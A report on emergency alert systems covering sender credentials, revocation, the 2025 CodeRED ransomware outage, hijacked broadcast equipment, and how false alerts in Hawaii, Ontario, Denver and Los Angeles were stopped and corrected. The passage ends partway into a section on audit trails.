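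Adding signatures is a harder choice for older broadcast equipment. Stations also pass alerts to one another as coded sounds, which work without the internet but carry very little data. An advisory council to the FCC estimated that a signature would add 8.6 seconds to each alert. If three stations in a chain each add that delay, the last audience hears the warning about 26 seconds later, which could matter if a tornado is nearby. Even with a signature, an attacker might replace the spoken part of the message or replay an old recording.

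#### The false national alert of 1971

At the time of the weekly test on 20 February 1971, a US teletype operator had one test tape and two tapes for real emergencies in front of him. He sent a real one by mistake at 9:33 a.m., according to the encyclopedia article *Emergency Broadcast System*. The message told stations to stop normal programming. It carried the code word "hatefulness", which matched the word stations held for that day, as Blakemore recounts on History.com. This successful authentication made the false alert more convincing.

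The code-word requirement then delayed the correction. Officials told stations of the error after about five minutes, but staff took 40 minutes to find the valid code word for a cancellation, "impish". This account comes from a writer named Schwartz, who posted an image of the original document and is quoted in Raw Story. The encyclopedia article mentions an earlier cancellation at 9:59 that reused the alert's code word. The two accounts are consistent, because a station that followed the rules could not have accepted the earlier cancellation as valid.

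One station, WTIC, checked the alert itself, found that it was an error and did not switch to emergency programming (WTIC Alumni Site). The simplest fix would have been to store the cancellation code beside the alert code, so that anyone who could send the alert could also cancel it.

### The life of a credential

A credential is something a person or system uses to prove its identity, such as a password or private key. In New Zealand, an agency must give the National Emergency Management Agency each new user's name, position, phone number and email address before that person uses the phone alert system. The user then trains on a copy of the portal, after which a senior colleague submits the signed training certificate and requests access to the live version.

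The national agency recommends a practice alert every month and requires at least one every three months, but its standard does not specify whether the portal suspends the account of a user who misses that minimum. Automatic suspension would keep users who are out of practice off the live system, but it could lock out the only officer available during a flood. A warning two weeks before the deadline would reduce that risk, as would restoring access as soon as the user completes a practice alert.

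Agencies must have procedures to remove access immediately after a resignation, a dismissal or a performance problem. The rule omits stolen passwords and moves to another job, although both can leave a working account with someone who should not have it. Removing a user can also put an agency below the normal minimum of six, so an agency with only six users needs another person already in training.

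Each year, the agency has to confirm on a form that it has enough users, but the form has no question about accounts belonging to people who have left. The national agency reviews users "periodically", with no stated interval. Comparing the account list with the staff list every month would reveal a forgotten account sooner.

Agencies and stations need to take the same care when they dispose of equipment. The final rule on broadcast security in the Federal Register (2026) cites a manufacturer's warning that second-hand alert equipment can still hold its previous owner's settings and credentials. The FCC had proposed that owners wipe this data before disposal, but left that out of the rule to reduce the burden on stations.

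#### The international register

Apps and websites that collect alerts from many countries need a way to identify official agencies. The International Telecommunication Union and the UN's weather agency, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), set up a register of them. Each country's permanent representative to the WMO should list all of that country's nationally recognised authorities, according to WMO's *Register of Alerting Authorities*. Only an editor designated by the representative can add or change an entry (WMO). New Zealand's 18 alerting agencies each have a registered number.

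The register lists alerting agencies and does not contain their alerts. It publishes a feed that changes whenever an official source changes, and the WMO tells organisations that redistribute alerts to subscribe to this feed. If a country removes an agency from the register, subscribers can stop showing that agency's alerts, but the agency's passwords and certificates still work on the country's national system.

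The entries stay current only if editors update them. In 2022, all 193 members had at least one record, but only 150 countries had an editor (WMO (2022)). In August 2026, the organisation was still asking members to nominate editors and update their official providers (WMO (2026)). An outdated entry could lead an app to ignore alerts from a newly authorised agency or accept alerts from one that is no longer authorised.

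### The CodeRED outage of November 2025

CodeRED, the commercial call and text service that Kerr County used in July 2025, also let many local agencies send phone alerts through IPAWS. Customers lost access on 10 November 2025 after a cyberattack on the vendor. *CodeRED Emergency Alerts Disrupted Across US After Ransomware Breach* (Constantinescu, 2025) attributes the outage to ransomware, which locks an organisation's data until it pays.

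Customers learned of the outage at different times. Weld County, Colorado, learned on 11 November that the vendor had taken the system offline the day before, and three days later the county was still waiting for replies to its calls and emails (Weld County's *CodeRED Alert System offline; no impacts to 9-1-1* (2025)). Los Alamos County, New Mexico, heard at 5:52 p.m. on 13 November, according to Los Alamos County's *CodeRED system limited due to security event* (2025).

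The federal gateway then disconnected authorities that used CodeRED to send alerts, "out of an abundance of caution" (City of Fort Worth, *Emergency Management & Communications Alert*, 2025). Beltrami County, Minnesota, later warned that the stolen data might include usernames and passwords (Muller, *CodeRED Decommissioned*, 2025). Someone with those details might have been able to send an alert in a county's name.

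But disconnecting the software also disconnected agencies that had done nothing wrong. Their calls and texts and their federal phone alerts looked like separate channels, yet both depended on one vendor. This was a common-cause failure, and its effect on each community depended on what the local agency had arranged beforehand:

- **Fort Worth** used back-up procedures and said it could still send federal phone alerts.
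- **Sonoma County**, California, reached IPAWS through neighbouring Napa County and had a second text and email service (Sonoma County).
- **Beltrami County** could ask the state to send phone alerts, which took longer. It had no way to place automated calls.
- **Stanton County** could not send local phone alerts. It relied on sirens, local media and direct notification by the sheriff's office and fire crews, while weather service alerts continued as usual (Stanton County EMA).
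- **Buncombe County**, North Carolina, listed its website, social media and news outlets, and said first responders might go door to door (Rewind Asheville's *Buncombe County Unable to Send Emergency Alerts Following Cyber Attack*).

At 3 a.m., a social media post is a poor substitute for a phone alert loud enough to wake people. Sonoma's approach was much better because it kept phone alerts and changed only the route used to send them.

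To restore the service, the vendor rebuilt it on another platform from a backup dated 31 March 2025, so anyone who had signed up since then had to do so again, according to the news aggregator Particle News' *Ransomware Attack on Legacy CodeRED Disrupts US Alerts*. If that is right, residents who registered after the July floods could have wrongly assumed they were still on the list.

### An emergency revocation, step by step

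In this invented case, a county officer finds an evacuation alert in her account that she did not write.

| Time (a.m.) | Action |
|---|---|
| 2:00 | The officer finds the alert and calls the gateway's 24-hour desk |
| 2:02 | The desk calls her back on the number she registered at enrolment |
| 2:04 | The desk suspends her account and the county's certificate, and holds its queued alerts |
| 2:06 | The regional office takes over warnings for the county |
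| 2:09 | The officer confirms that one of the queued alerts, a flood warning, is genuine |
| 2:11 | The regional office sends the flood warning with its own credentials |

One person should be able to suspend access, because each minute of delay gives a thief time to send an alert. Restoring it should require two people to agree. The desk needs to call back to confirm a suspension request because an attacker could pretend to be a county's officer and ask for the suspension to stop the county from sending alerts. If only the officer's password were at risk, the desk could suspend her account and leave her colleagues able to send. In this case, nobody yet knows whether the thief also has the county's key, so the desk should suspend the whole county's access.

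Revoking a sender's access takes effect only where the change has arrived. With a central gateway like IPAWS, one change blocks a county from every channel behind it. Other systems store a list of revoked certificates on each receiver. If receivers update the list once an hour, someone with a stolen key could keep sending alerts for up to an hour, and a receiver without an internet link may never get the update. Certificates that last only a day would limit the damage, but an internet outage longer than a day would block genuine senders too. Theft of the gateway's own key would be much worse, because every station would need a new certificate, and in 2019 even 11 days looked tight for a planned replacement.

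The desk can't rely on the time written in each queued alert, since a thief with the key can put any time on a forged alert and sign it. It should use the time the gateway received each alert, and ask the county about any that arrived after the earliest time the key could have been stolen. Deleting the whole queue would have lost a real flood warning. A false alert that phones have already shown needs a cancellation, because revoking the key doesn't remove it.

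The regional office needs its own account on different software, with permission to cover the county, so that people can still be warned if the agency can't send alerts itself. New Zealand already lets one agency send for another. The two offices should rehearse the handover and time it, because a backup that takes 40 minutes would be too slow for a flash flood.

The county needs new keys and passwords before it returns to the gateway. After the CodeRED attack, an expert quoted in CPO Magazine also advised agencies to replace the keys and tokens that connect their software to other systems, review who has administrator access and practise for a failure of the alert system. The county should then send a test message, and the regional office should hand back control only after the test succeeds.

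### Credentials for a software agent

A software agent is a program that can choose and carry out steps such as reading river gauges, drafting an alert and sending it. A search found no public-alert standard that covers credentials for such agents, but most of the credential rules for people still make sense for them.

The agent should have its own credential. If it used the duty officer's login, the agency could not revoke its access without also revoking the officer's, and investigators could not tell which of them had sent an alert. At enrolment, the agency would record the software version, a named person responsible for it, the hazards and area it may cover, and the channels it may use. An agent that only drafts flood alerts for one river, for example, does not need to be able to send anything.

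For an agent, tests on past floods, quiet days and broken gauges would replace a training course. The agent could easily send a practice alert every day. A new version should go through enrolment again, because an update can change how the agent behaves even if its name and key stay the same.

Revocation is more urgent when an agent can send alerts quickly. An agent that sends one alert a second could send 300 in the five minutes an officer takes to suspend it. A limit of three an hour would reduce that to three. The system should pass any further alerts to an officer instead of discarding them, since a fast-rising river could justify a fourth.

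To revoke the agent's access, the agency has to stop the running program and any copies, and cancel every credential it holds. If staff close only its gateway account, it might still change the maps or templates that officers will use later. Staff also need to review its unsent drafts the same way they review a person's queued alerts.

When an agency revokes the agent's access, someone or something must also take over its work. If the agency has cut its night staff because the agent monitors the river, revoking access at 3 a.m. could prevent false alerts but leave a flood undetected. A simple rule based on gauge readings, running under a separate credential, could call an officer in the meantime.

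### False broadcasts that bypass the checks

An attacker who controls equipment downstream of a station's signature check doesn't need a credential from the alerting authority to broadcast a false alert. In 2025 and 2026, attackers took over poorly secured equipment at US radio stations and broadcast emergency tones, an offensive song and promotional material, according to the Federal Register. Stations in Texas and Virginia were among those affected (Infosecurity Magazine's *FCC Warns of Hackers Hijacking Radio Equipment For False Alerts*). The FCC had urged stations to improve their security in 2020, 2022 and November 2025, but the attacks continued.

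In June 2026 the FCC adopted the first mandatory cybersecurity standards for the Emergency Alert System (Coats, 2026, *After Cyber Attacks, FCC Mandates EAS Security for Radio*). Since 29 September, stations have had to use strong passwords or an equivalent, install security updates promptly and prevent unauthorised access to their equipment over the internet. Nearly a quarter of alert equipment in the 2023 test had outdated or unsupported software. The FCC puts the total cost at no more than $26 million a year, or about $1,000 for each station or other provider. It refused to exempt small stations, partly because a false alert from one can spread to others that relay it.

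The rule omits an earlier proposal that stations notify the FCC of unauthorised access. This saves small stations some work, but a gateway or neighbouring station can't block a compromised source that nobody has reported.

The FCC did not extend the requirements to phone alerts, because it knew of no successful attack on the US phone system. The lack of known attacks is weak evidence of safety when one false alert could reach millions of people. IBTimes UK's *Alien Invasion Phone Alert Hoax Exposes Emergency System Hack* (2026) reported that in June 2026 a hacker sent false warnings of an alien invasion to seven Brazilian cities through the civil defence system. The evidence does not establish the article's claim that the US phone system has the same flaw, since the FCC's new rule concerns broadcasters' equipment.

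On 2 November 2026, attackers used the Russian emergency ministry's mobile app to send an obscene message about a nuclear launch. The ministry said that its public warning system, which uses sirens, loudspeakers, texts and broadcasts, was separate and unaffected (Penzainform's *Хакеры взломали приложение МЧС и разослали фейки* (2026)). People who saw the message in an official app had little reason to know that the two systems were separate, but the separation meant the ministry still had other channels for telling them the message was false.

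## Stopping a wrong alert and cancelling one already sent

It is better to stop a wrong alert before it leaves the agency's system. The agency can use a separate channel to tell people that an alert was false, but some of them may already be in their cars by then.

### Four kinds of override

An override is a human action that blocks, changes, forces or cancels what an automated system would do. Before an alert goes out, staff need four kinds, and each can cause an error of its own. A workable set of rules might look like this:

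| Override | Who may use it | How long it lasts | New error it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one alert | The duty officer | That alert only | A missed alert |
| Change the text or area | The duty officer, with a second person if the area shrinks | That alert and its updates | People left out, or a wrong instruction |
| Suspend an automated source | The duty officer for 30 minutes; two people for any extension | Until the time limit | Every real event in that period missed |
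| Force an alert the machine did not propose | Any authorised sender | Until the alert expires | A false alert |

An officer can block an alert only if there is a review window, so nobody could have blocked the false ShakeAlert message of December 2025. Where there is a window, each block should apply to only one proposed alert. Suppose a river gauge jumps by two metres because a crew is cleaning it, and the officer blocks the flood alert. If that block lasted all night, it would also stop the alert for a real flood at 3 a.m. The system should therefore propose the alert again if another gauge rises.

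Editing a draft alert is quicker than blocking it and starting again, and it suits a draft with the right hazard but the wrong street. Reducing the area is riskier than enlarging it, because anyone the officer leaves out gets no warning. The screen should name the places the change removes, because a name is easier to check than a line on a map.

Suspending a source makes sense when a fault keeps producing false alerts. Suppose a broken sensor network sends one false alert a day, while a real event occurs once in 100 days and nothing else would detect it. With the earlier values of 20 for a timely warning and 1 for a false alert, a day's suspension prevents 1 unit of harm and loses 0.2 units of expected benefit. But if engineers repair the network that evening and nobody switches it back on for ten days, the agency loses another 2 units without preventing any false alerts. A suspension should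 end automatically unless two people renew it, and someone should watch the hazard by other means during the suspension.

Staff need to force an alert when people can see a hazard that the system has not detected, such as water over a road upstream of the nearest gauge. The software should let them do this without a matching sensor reading. But Washington's staff used the same freedom to sound tsunami sirens for a warning in Alaska, so a forced alert needs its own quick check, such as a call to whoever reported the hazard.

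### Checks before release

An officer who practises on one system and sends real alerts on another has to know which one is on the screen. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018), which presents the FCC's early findings on that case, reports that agencies commonly run live alerts on a separate web domain or in a separate program from tests. Some alert software also marks the test version with colours or a watermark. The buttons should still be in the same places in both versions, because an officer who has practised on a different layout will be slower in an emergency.

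A map shows the area an alert will cover, and a recipient count shows roughly how many people it will reach. Cell broadcast has no list of phones, so the count has to be an estimate, such as the number of residents in the area. If an officer means to alert roughly 1,000 people in two city blocks and the screen shows 700,000, the mistake is obvious even if the estimate is off by a few hundred.

*FEMA’s Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018), by the US Department of Homeland Security's Office of Inspector General, found that FEMA recommended preview and cancellation functions in alert software but did not require them. In the report, a Pennsylvania official said the state's software had no preview. The city of Monterey Park, California, sent a live message instead of a test, and its software had no way to cancel it. FEMA had first raised the problem with vendors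 in 2015. After the review, it agreed to add both functions to its agreements with alerting agencies by October 2019.

A plausibility limit flags an alert that would be unusual, such as a police incident that covers a whole city. It should prompt the officer to confirm the alert rather than simply block it, because a real chemical cloud can be that large. A fixed limit can also cause a missed alert without anyone noticing. In June 2017, Florida officials tried to send a child abduction alert to 54 places, unaware that their software accepted no more than 31. The DHS Office of Inspector General found that the other 23 received nothing.

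Templates save minutes and keep tired officers from leaving out an instruction. But they let someone send a missile alert in a few clicks, and Wiley thought Hawaii's templates made it easy to send an alert without concentrating on the text. Test templates should be in a separate menu and contain the word "exercise", so that a test alert sent live by mistake at least looks like a test.

A confirmation step works only if an officer can't complete it out of habit. Someone who clicks "yes" for every practice alert will click it for a real one too. Typing the name of the area and the word "real" takes a few seconds longer and makes the officer look at both. Typing does not help if the officer mistakenly believes there is a hazard, because they will type the same words. To catch that mistake, the agency needs a second person or a separate source of information.

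### Denver's three errors of 2026

In January 2026, Denver officials tried to tell people within two blocks to shelter in place, but a software fault sent the message to the whole city, according to CBS News' *Denver tornado alarms sounded by mistake when official "skipped" protocols, officials say*. In Denver7's *Denver 911 investigates why a localized emergency alert was mistakenly pushed citywide*, the city's 911 director said the vendor had to rewrite some of its code. A map of the officer's intended area would probably have looked right. A count based on the finished message could have exposed the error, but only if the fault occurred before the message left the officer's screen. After that, only the vendor or the gateway could have compared the intended area with the one used.

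On a Saturday in April, people across Denver received an "all clear" for an emergency they had never heard about. Residents told Denver7 they wondered what was clear and why they had missed the original alert. The director did not yet know whether the cause was technical or human. CBS News later reported that a city official had apparently sent the message citywide by accident after a reported robbery.

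A mistaken all-clear can endanger people, even though nobody evacuates in response to it. If a gas leak had been keeping people indoors elsewhere in the city, some of them could have taken the message as permission to leave. The officer should not have to choose the area again for an all-clear. The software can copy it from the original alert, and the text can name the street and the incident so that other people know it isn't about them.

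In the third error, a fire department employee heard of an unconfirmed tornado through a non-emergency call and activated the sirens by hand, without the verification the city's procedure requires. A tornado watch was in effect, meaning tornadoes were possible, but the National Weather Service had issued no tornado warning. One family spent nearly an hour in their basement before learning of the mistake.

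The employee used a manual control, so no map, count or template could have stopped this. Denver gives siren access to its emergency office, the airport and a special fire department team so that someone can react quickly. Removing the fire department's access would prevent some false alerts but could delay a real one when the other two are busy.

By the earlier formula, sounding the sirens at once would be right if nobody had time to check and more than about one in 20 such reports were true. Denver's staff probably did have time for a one-minute call to the weather service, whose radar data could have greatly raised or lowered the estimated chance of a tornado. A better rule would require the call but let the employee sound the sirens if nobody answers within a minute.

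### Los Angeles County, January 2025

The Kenneth Fire broke out on 9 January 2025, two days after other destructive wildfires had started in Los Angeles County. At 3:56 p.m., an evacuation alert for the area near the fire went to the phones of nearly 10 million residents across the county and some people in neighbouring counties, although the county had intended it only for Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills, according to Los Angeles County's *Emergency Alert Sent in Error* (2025).

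County staff had set the area correctly. Insurance Journal reported that a congressional inquiry found the location was never saved to the federal gateway, and that the software vendor, Genasys, believed a network disruption might have been responsible. The text did not name the affected places, so people far from the fire could not tell that the alert was not for them. The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025), which led the inquiry, blamed software failure, vague wording and a lack of federal standards.

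A second officer looking at the same screen would probably have approved this alert, because the area on it was right. The useful check is a read-back, in which the software retrieves the message from the gateway and compares it with the draft before release. If the area is missing, the system should hold the message and notify the officer at once. Holding it could endanger people near the fire, who would wait for the warning while the network recovered, so the officer needs a way to send it anyway, with the towns named in the first line.

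A 30-second read-back would add only about 2 per cent to the time an evacuation notice takes to reach the public. In that month's fires, notices took 20 to 30 minutes, according to the Associated Press (2025), compared with 30 to 60 minutes under an older system.

LAist reported that the county sent a correction within minutes, as loud as the first alert, explaining that the original was for West Hills. But phones kept sounding old alerts over the following days. In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) called these "echo" alerts and said that both the vendor's software and outside tracking systems showed no active messages at the gateway. Another false alarm came at 4:24 a.m., this time without a loud correction.

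Officials tried suspending alerts. In messages obtained by ABC News, they wrote that they had no active alerts "in an effort to control this error" but that their efforts had so far failed to stop the false ones. While no alert is active, anyone who drives into a dangerous area or switches on a phone there gets no current warning from that channel. Timestamps would at least have helped people recognise an old message, and the congressional report recommended adding them, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *False wildfire alerts in LA blamed on software failure*.

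The cause of the first alert is still uncertain. The vendor traced it to one version of its user interface, but nobody could reproduce the fault. The congressional report suggested that the county's independent review look further into the vendor's explanation. According to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, it left the incident out, and one county official explained that the review covered only the Palisades and Eaton fires.

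### Hawaii, 13 January 2018

Hawaii's emergency management agency had spent months practising for a missile attack. On Saturday 13 January 2018, the night supervisor ran an unannounced drill during the 8 a.m. shift change. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the departing staff, and so was not in the room to oversee it.

The night supervisor phoned the day shift and played a recording that imitated a call from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region. It began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise", but it also contained the sentence "this is not a drill", which belonged to the script for a real attack. Three officers heard it over a loudspeaker. The one at the alert terminal later stated in writing that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and believed the attack was real.

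He opened a menu that contained both test and live alerts, and chose the live missile alert. The confirmation prompt had the same wording as the one for tests, and he clicked "yes". At 8:07, phones across the state showed a message saying that a missile was on its way and telling people to take shelter immediately.

Investigators could not settle whether the officer had acted on a false belief or chosen the wrong menu item, and the FCC had not been able to interview him. In the state's inquiry, *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018*, Oliveira (2018) wrote that the officer activated the alert "erroneously" and recorded colleagues' complaints that he had confused drills with real events at least twice before. A clearer prompt might have stopped him if he chose the wrong item by accident, but not if he believed the missile was real. Requiring a second officer's approval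 would have worked in both cases because, as McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee on behalf of the FCC in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, everyone else in the room knew it was an exercise.

The agency noticed its mistake within a minute, when the officer's own phone sounded the alert. It told the governor and the county agencies at 8:09, and by 8:10 it had confirmed with Pacific Command that no missile was coming, but the public still did not know this. At about 8:12 a supervisor told the officer to cancel the alert. He did not respond, so a colleague took over his mouse and cancelled it.

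The cancellation stopped the alert from reaching phones that had been switched off or out of range. It displayed nothing on phones that had already shown the alert, so people who had taken shelter did not learn from it that they could come out.

At 8:20 the agency posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency* treats this as the first authoritative public correction, 13 minutes after the alert. Only people who followed or checked those accounts would have seen it. The governor repeated the message at 8:24 and later explained that he could not do so sooner because he did not know his Twitter password. Meanwhile, calls from the public overwhelmed the agency's phone lines. Its staff had access to priority phone services for emergencies, but none reported using them, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final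 Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

At 8:26 an official called FEMA for advice and got no answer. Staff then discussed which type of message to use for the correction. They reached FEMA at 8:30, and after 45 seconds everyone on the call agreed on a "civil emergency message". A deputy chief logged in remotely at about 8:31 and wrote the correction, which went out at 8:45, 38 minutes after the false alert.

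Accounts differ on why the agency called FEMA. Oliveira concluded that the agency wrongly believed it had to consult FEMA first. Staff told the DHS Office of Inspector General that they knew they didn't need permission, but wanted advice because the original alert was so serious. Only about five minutes passed between the first call and the agreement, so the call accounts for a small part of the delay.

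Lack of preparation explains much more of the delay. The agency's missile checklist had 20 steps, none of them for a false alert, and staff had practised with it 26 times. The agency's planners had already noticed that it needed an all-clear message. Oliveira found that preparing one in the previous two months would have prevented the delay. A colleague was using the alert software at 8:12, about five minutes after the alert, and could have sent the correction then if the menu had included a "false alert" message.

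The agency added an all-clear message within two weeks and required two people to approve every test and every real alert. It also suspended its missile drills. Suspending the drills removed the immediate danger, but staff who never practise will be slower with a real warning. McGinnis recommended regular tests in a closed environment, such as FEMA's test laboratory, where a mistake can't reach the public.

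### Ontario, 12 January 2020

Almost exactly two years later, on Sunday 12 January 2020, Ontario sent a false alert about the Pickering Nuclear Generating Station. This account follows the Government of Ontario's official investigation. As a routine test at the start of each shift, duty officers at the provincial emergency operations centre logged in to the live alert system and out again, then logged in to the training system and sent a practice alert. That day, an officer logged in to the live system, believed they had switched to the training system, and sent a prepared message about an incident at the plant.

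The live and training systems accepted the same login, used identical templates and could be open at the same time. They differed mainly in font, background colour and the words "live" and "training". The live system also displayed warnings that a real alert would follow and required the officer to re-enter the password. The officer continued past the warnings and re-entered the password without noticing that this was the live system. The officer was working a seventh day in a row and a third consecutive 12-hour shift. Both officers on duty had about six weeks' experience in the centre.

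| Time (a.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:23 | The alert reaches phones, radio and television |
| 7:25 | The officer tells an off-duty supervisor, who advises following the cancellation procedure |
| 7:27 to 7:33 | An on-call supervisor asks how to send a cancellation; the second officer is unsure |
| 7:41 to 7:54 | Pelmorex, the company that runs the alert system, tells staff that the alert has expired and needs no further action |
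| 8:03 | Senior officials receive an email about a power outage at the plant |
| 8:06 | The plant's operator, Ontario Power Generation, tweets that the alert was an error |
| 8:10 | Communications staff send a draft correction to a supervisor |
| 8:15 | The deputy solicitor general asks to approve all further messages |
| 8:43 | The deputy solicitor general approves the draft |
| 8:55 | Two supervisors confirm that the correction will interrupt phones and broadcasts |
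| 9:11 | The correction goes out, 108 minutes after the alert |

Unlike Hawaii, Ontario already had a written procedure, "End Alert", that covered alerts sent in error. It required the duty officer to draft an end message in the same format as the original. Nobody mentioned it that morning. Staff talked about "retracting" the alert, "cancelling" it, "pulling it down" or letting it "expire", and the centre had no template for any of these. Most managers had no training on the system and no access to it, so they could not easily give instructions when the officers asked for them.

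Pelmorex repeatedly advised against a second alert. It later argued that another interruption would undermine public trust in the system, and provincial staff said Pelmorex was worried about alert fatigue. This was bad advice because the people who would receive the second message had already received the first, and many were still waiting to hear whether a nuclear accident had happened. A less intrusive message would not have gone directly to phones, televisions or radios. Ontario's Cabinet Office pointed out at 8:24 that other channels would not reach as many people.

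The email about a power outage caused more confusion. One unit at Pickering was shut down for maintenance and had briefly lost power to some equipment at 1:21 a.m. The outage was unrelated to the alert, but senior officials thought for a time that the two might be connected. A call to the plant could settle that quickly, and Canada's nuclear regulator, the CNSC, had made one before 8 a.m., according to its *Emergency Management Ontario (EMO) False Alert* (2020).

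The regulator also knew early that the alert was a mistake, because its duty officer had called the operations centre. It did not announce this on Twitter until 8:46, and its website stopped responding under heavy traffic. The regulator later planned an agreement with provinces and plant operators on who informs the public when the responsible authority is slow to do so.

Afterwards, Ontario introduced separate logins for the two systems, required two officers for each test and marked test messages clearly. It also wrote "end alert" templates in English and French. Both messages that morning had been in English only, and emergency translations had a normal target of 30 minutes. Trainees had raised the Hawaii case during a course in November 2019, but their instructors gave no specific guidance on preventing or correcting a similar mistake.

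### Where the minutes went

The next table divides both delays into stages, because an agency cannot tell from the total alone what to fix. In Ontario some stages overlapped, so only the times for noticing, deciding and sending add up to 108 minutes.

| Stage | Hawaii | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the mistake | 1 minute | 2 minutes at most |
| Decide how to correct it | 22 minutes (8:08 to 8:30) | 90 minutes (7:25 to 8:55) |
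| Obtain authority or advice | 1 minute (8:30 to 8:31) | 28 minutes, during the decision |
| Compose the message | 14 minutes, with sending | First draft ready by 8:10, during the decision |
| Send it | Included above | 16 minutes (8:55 to 9:11) |

Both agencies noticed their mistakes almost immediately, so better monitoring would have saved hardly any time. They spent most of the delay deciding what to do. Hawaii used part of those 22 minutes for useful work, such as telling the counties and broadcasters, but nobody prepared a phone message. Ontario had a usable draft after 47 minutes, but the public waited another 61 minutes to receive it.

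The last stage, writing and sending the correction, was also slow. Neither of Hawaii's official timelines separates the two steps, and the Ontario investigation doesn't explain the final 16 minutes. Ontario officials asked to change the wording after a supervisor had sent the approved text to the centre, which may have contributed to the delay. A prewritten message would have shortened this stage in both places.

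### A cancellation procedure

Agencies can make most of these decisions in advance. The FCC's rules did not push them to do so in 2018. States had to describe how they would send emergency information, but the rules did not specify that their plans cover preventing or correcting false alerts, as the FCC acknowledged that year. This invented procedure starts when someone on duty notices a false alert:

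1. **Within one minute**, an officer stops further transmission of the alert. This needs no approval.
2. **Within three minutes**, a colleague calls the source of the original information, such as a tsunami centre or a power plant, to make sure that no real hazard exists.
3. **Within four minutes**, the officer opens the prewritten correction. The software fills in the area, channels and time of the original alert, and the officer checks these and sends the message.
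4. **At the same time**, the colleague posts the same words online and sends them to broadcasters, neighbouring agencies and the emergency call centre.
5. **Within ten minutes**, they check phones and broadcasts in the area, and send the correction again on any channel where it has not arrived.

An officer alone at night would have to do these steps in order, and could set a recorded message to answer the public's calls. The agency should also name someone to take over if the officer freezes, as one did in Hawaii.

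A prewritten correction might be: "FALSE ALERT. There is no missile threat to Hawaii. The 8:07 a.m. alert was a mistake. You can leave shelter." People need the time to identify which alert was wrong, because they may have received several. They need the last sentence because "alert cancelled" doesn't tell them what to do. If an alert went to the wrong area, the correction has to state who is still in danger: "The 3:56 p.m. evacuation warning applies only to Calabasas, Agoura Hills and part of West Hills."

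The correction should go to everyone who received the alert, on the same channels and just as loudly, as the FCC recommended after Hawaii's false alert. Cell broadcast reaches whoever is in the target area, and some people who received the alert will have fled. After a false tsunami alert, the agency should therefore include the roads inland and the places where people gather. If the alert woke people at 4 a.m., a silent notification is not enough, because people packing a car may not look at their phones. An exception makes sense when the alert system itself is faulty, as in Los Angeles County, because another message might also reach the wrong people.

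Anyone authorised to send an alert alone should also be authorised in advance to correct it alone, after the call in the second step. The deputy solicitor general's approval may have improved Ontario's wording a little, but the public waited 28 minutes for it. An agency can get the same benefit by asking senior officials to approve the template once a year.

Parallel channels help people who missed the correction or doubt it, but they fail in predictable ways. Hawaii's phone lines jammed, the Canadian nuclear regulator's website went down, and a governor could not log in. The agency can prepare for all three problems by arranging priority phone access, setting up a simple web page that can handle heavy traffic, and giving each password to more than one person.

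### Update and cancel messages in CAP

In the Common Alerting Protocol, an "Update" replaces an earlier message with new content, while a "Cancel" only withdraws it. Both use the "references" field to identify that message. This one would cancel the invented flood alert for Mill Lane six minutes after it went out:

```xml
<alert xmlns="urn:oasis:names:tc:emergency:cap:1.2">
  <identifier>FLOOD-0418</identifier>
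  <sender>alerts@county.example</sender>
  <sent>2026-03-14T15:26:00-07:00</sent>
  <status>Actual</status>
  <msgType>Cancel</msgType>
  <scope>Public</scope>
  <references>alerts@county.example,FLOOD-0417,2026-03-14T15:20:00-07:00</references>
</alert>
```

The format allows this message, but it contains no text for people to read. Equipment that receives it can stop repeating the flood alert, but the residents of Mill Lane keep walking uphill because nobody has told them the alert was cancelled. Hawaii's cancellation at 8:12 had much the same effect. An agency therefore also needs to send a readable correction, either as text in the cancellation, if the receiving channels display it, or as a new alert.

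A cancellation must reference the original alert exactly. If three flood alerts are active and an officer copies the wrong identifier, the equipment may withdraw a valid warning and leave the false one running. The software should let the officer pick the alert from a list that shows its headline and area, then fill in the reference automatically.

An update is suitable when the hazard is real but the alert has a detail wrong, such as an old arrival time or an area that is too large. But on cell broadcast, an update with a smaller area goes only to phones inside the new area. Suppose a county warns 10,000 people, then learns that only 2,000 are in danger and updates the alert for those 2,000. The other 8,000 don't receive the update and keep evacuating. The county has to send them a separate message, or send everyone a single text that names the places still at risk, as Los Angeles County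 did.

### The risk of cancelling a true warning

A wrong cancellation can do more harm than the alert it withdraws, because people who were safe may return to danger. Let q be the probability that the hazard is real, given everything the agency now knows. Let B be the benefit of leaving the warning in place if the hazard is real, and C the further disruption it causes if the hazard is not. The threshold is the same as for sending, so cancelling is better, on average, when

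q < C / (B + C)

If B is 20 and C is 1, an agency should cancel only if it is more than about 95 per cent sure that the alert is false. If there is a 10 per cent chance that the hazard is real, cancelling would on average save 0.9 units of disruption but lose 2 units of protection.

The Hawaii and Ontario alerts were far below the threshold within minutes. They had come from a drill and a routine test, and a call to Pacific Command or the plant could rule out a real emergency at the same time. A doubtful sensor reading is harder to judge. If one gauge reports a flood and a second shows nothing, the first may be broken, or the water may not have reached the second yet. Meanwhile, the agency can send an update that says it is checking the alert, tells people to stay on high ground and gives the time of the next message.

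Cancelling an alert that went to too large an area can also mislead people who are still in danger. The Kenneth Fire was burning when Los Angeles County corrected its countywide warning, and a message that read only "sent in error" could have persuaded people near the fire to stay at home. A correction should first address the people who still need to act, then tell everyone else that the warning doesn't apply to them.

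If the agency finds that it has cancelled a true warning, it should immediately send a new alert with a new identifier, because some receiving equipment may ignore an update to a cancelled message. The agency should begin the text by telling people to disregard the cancellation. A brief explanation of what changed, such as "a second gauge now confirms the flood", gives people who have now received three messages a reason to believe the last one.

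## What the audit trail should record

After a false, late or missed alert, the agency needs the audit trail to find out what happened, and outsiders need it to check the agency's account. The audit trail is a time-stamped record of the information available to the system and its operators, the decisions made and the actions taken. Software has to record most of this as events happen, because people under pressure forget the order of events and some never give their account. For example, the FCC could not interview the officer who sent Hawaii's false missile alert.

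### Six questions for an investigator

An investigator has to answer six questions, and each was hard to answer in at least one documented case.

| Question | A case in which the answer was missing or disputed |
|---|---|
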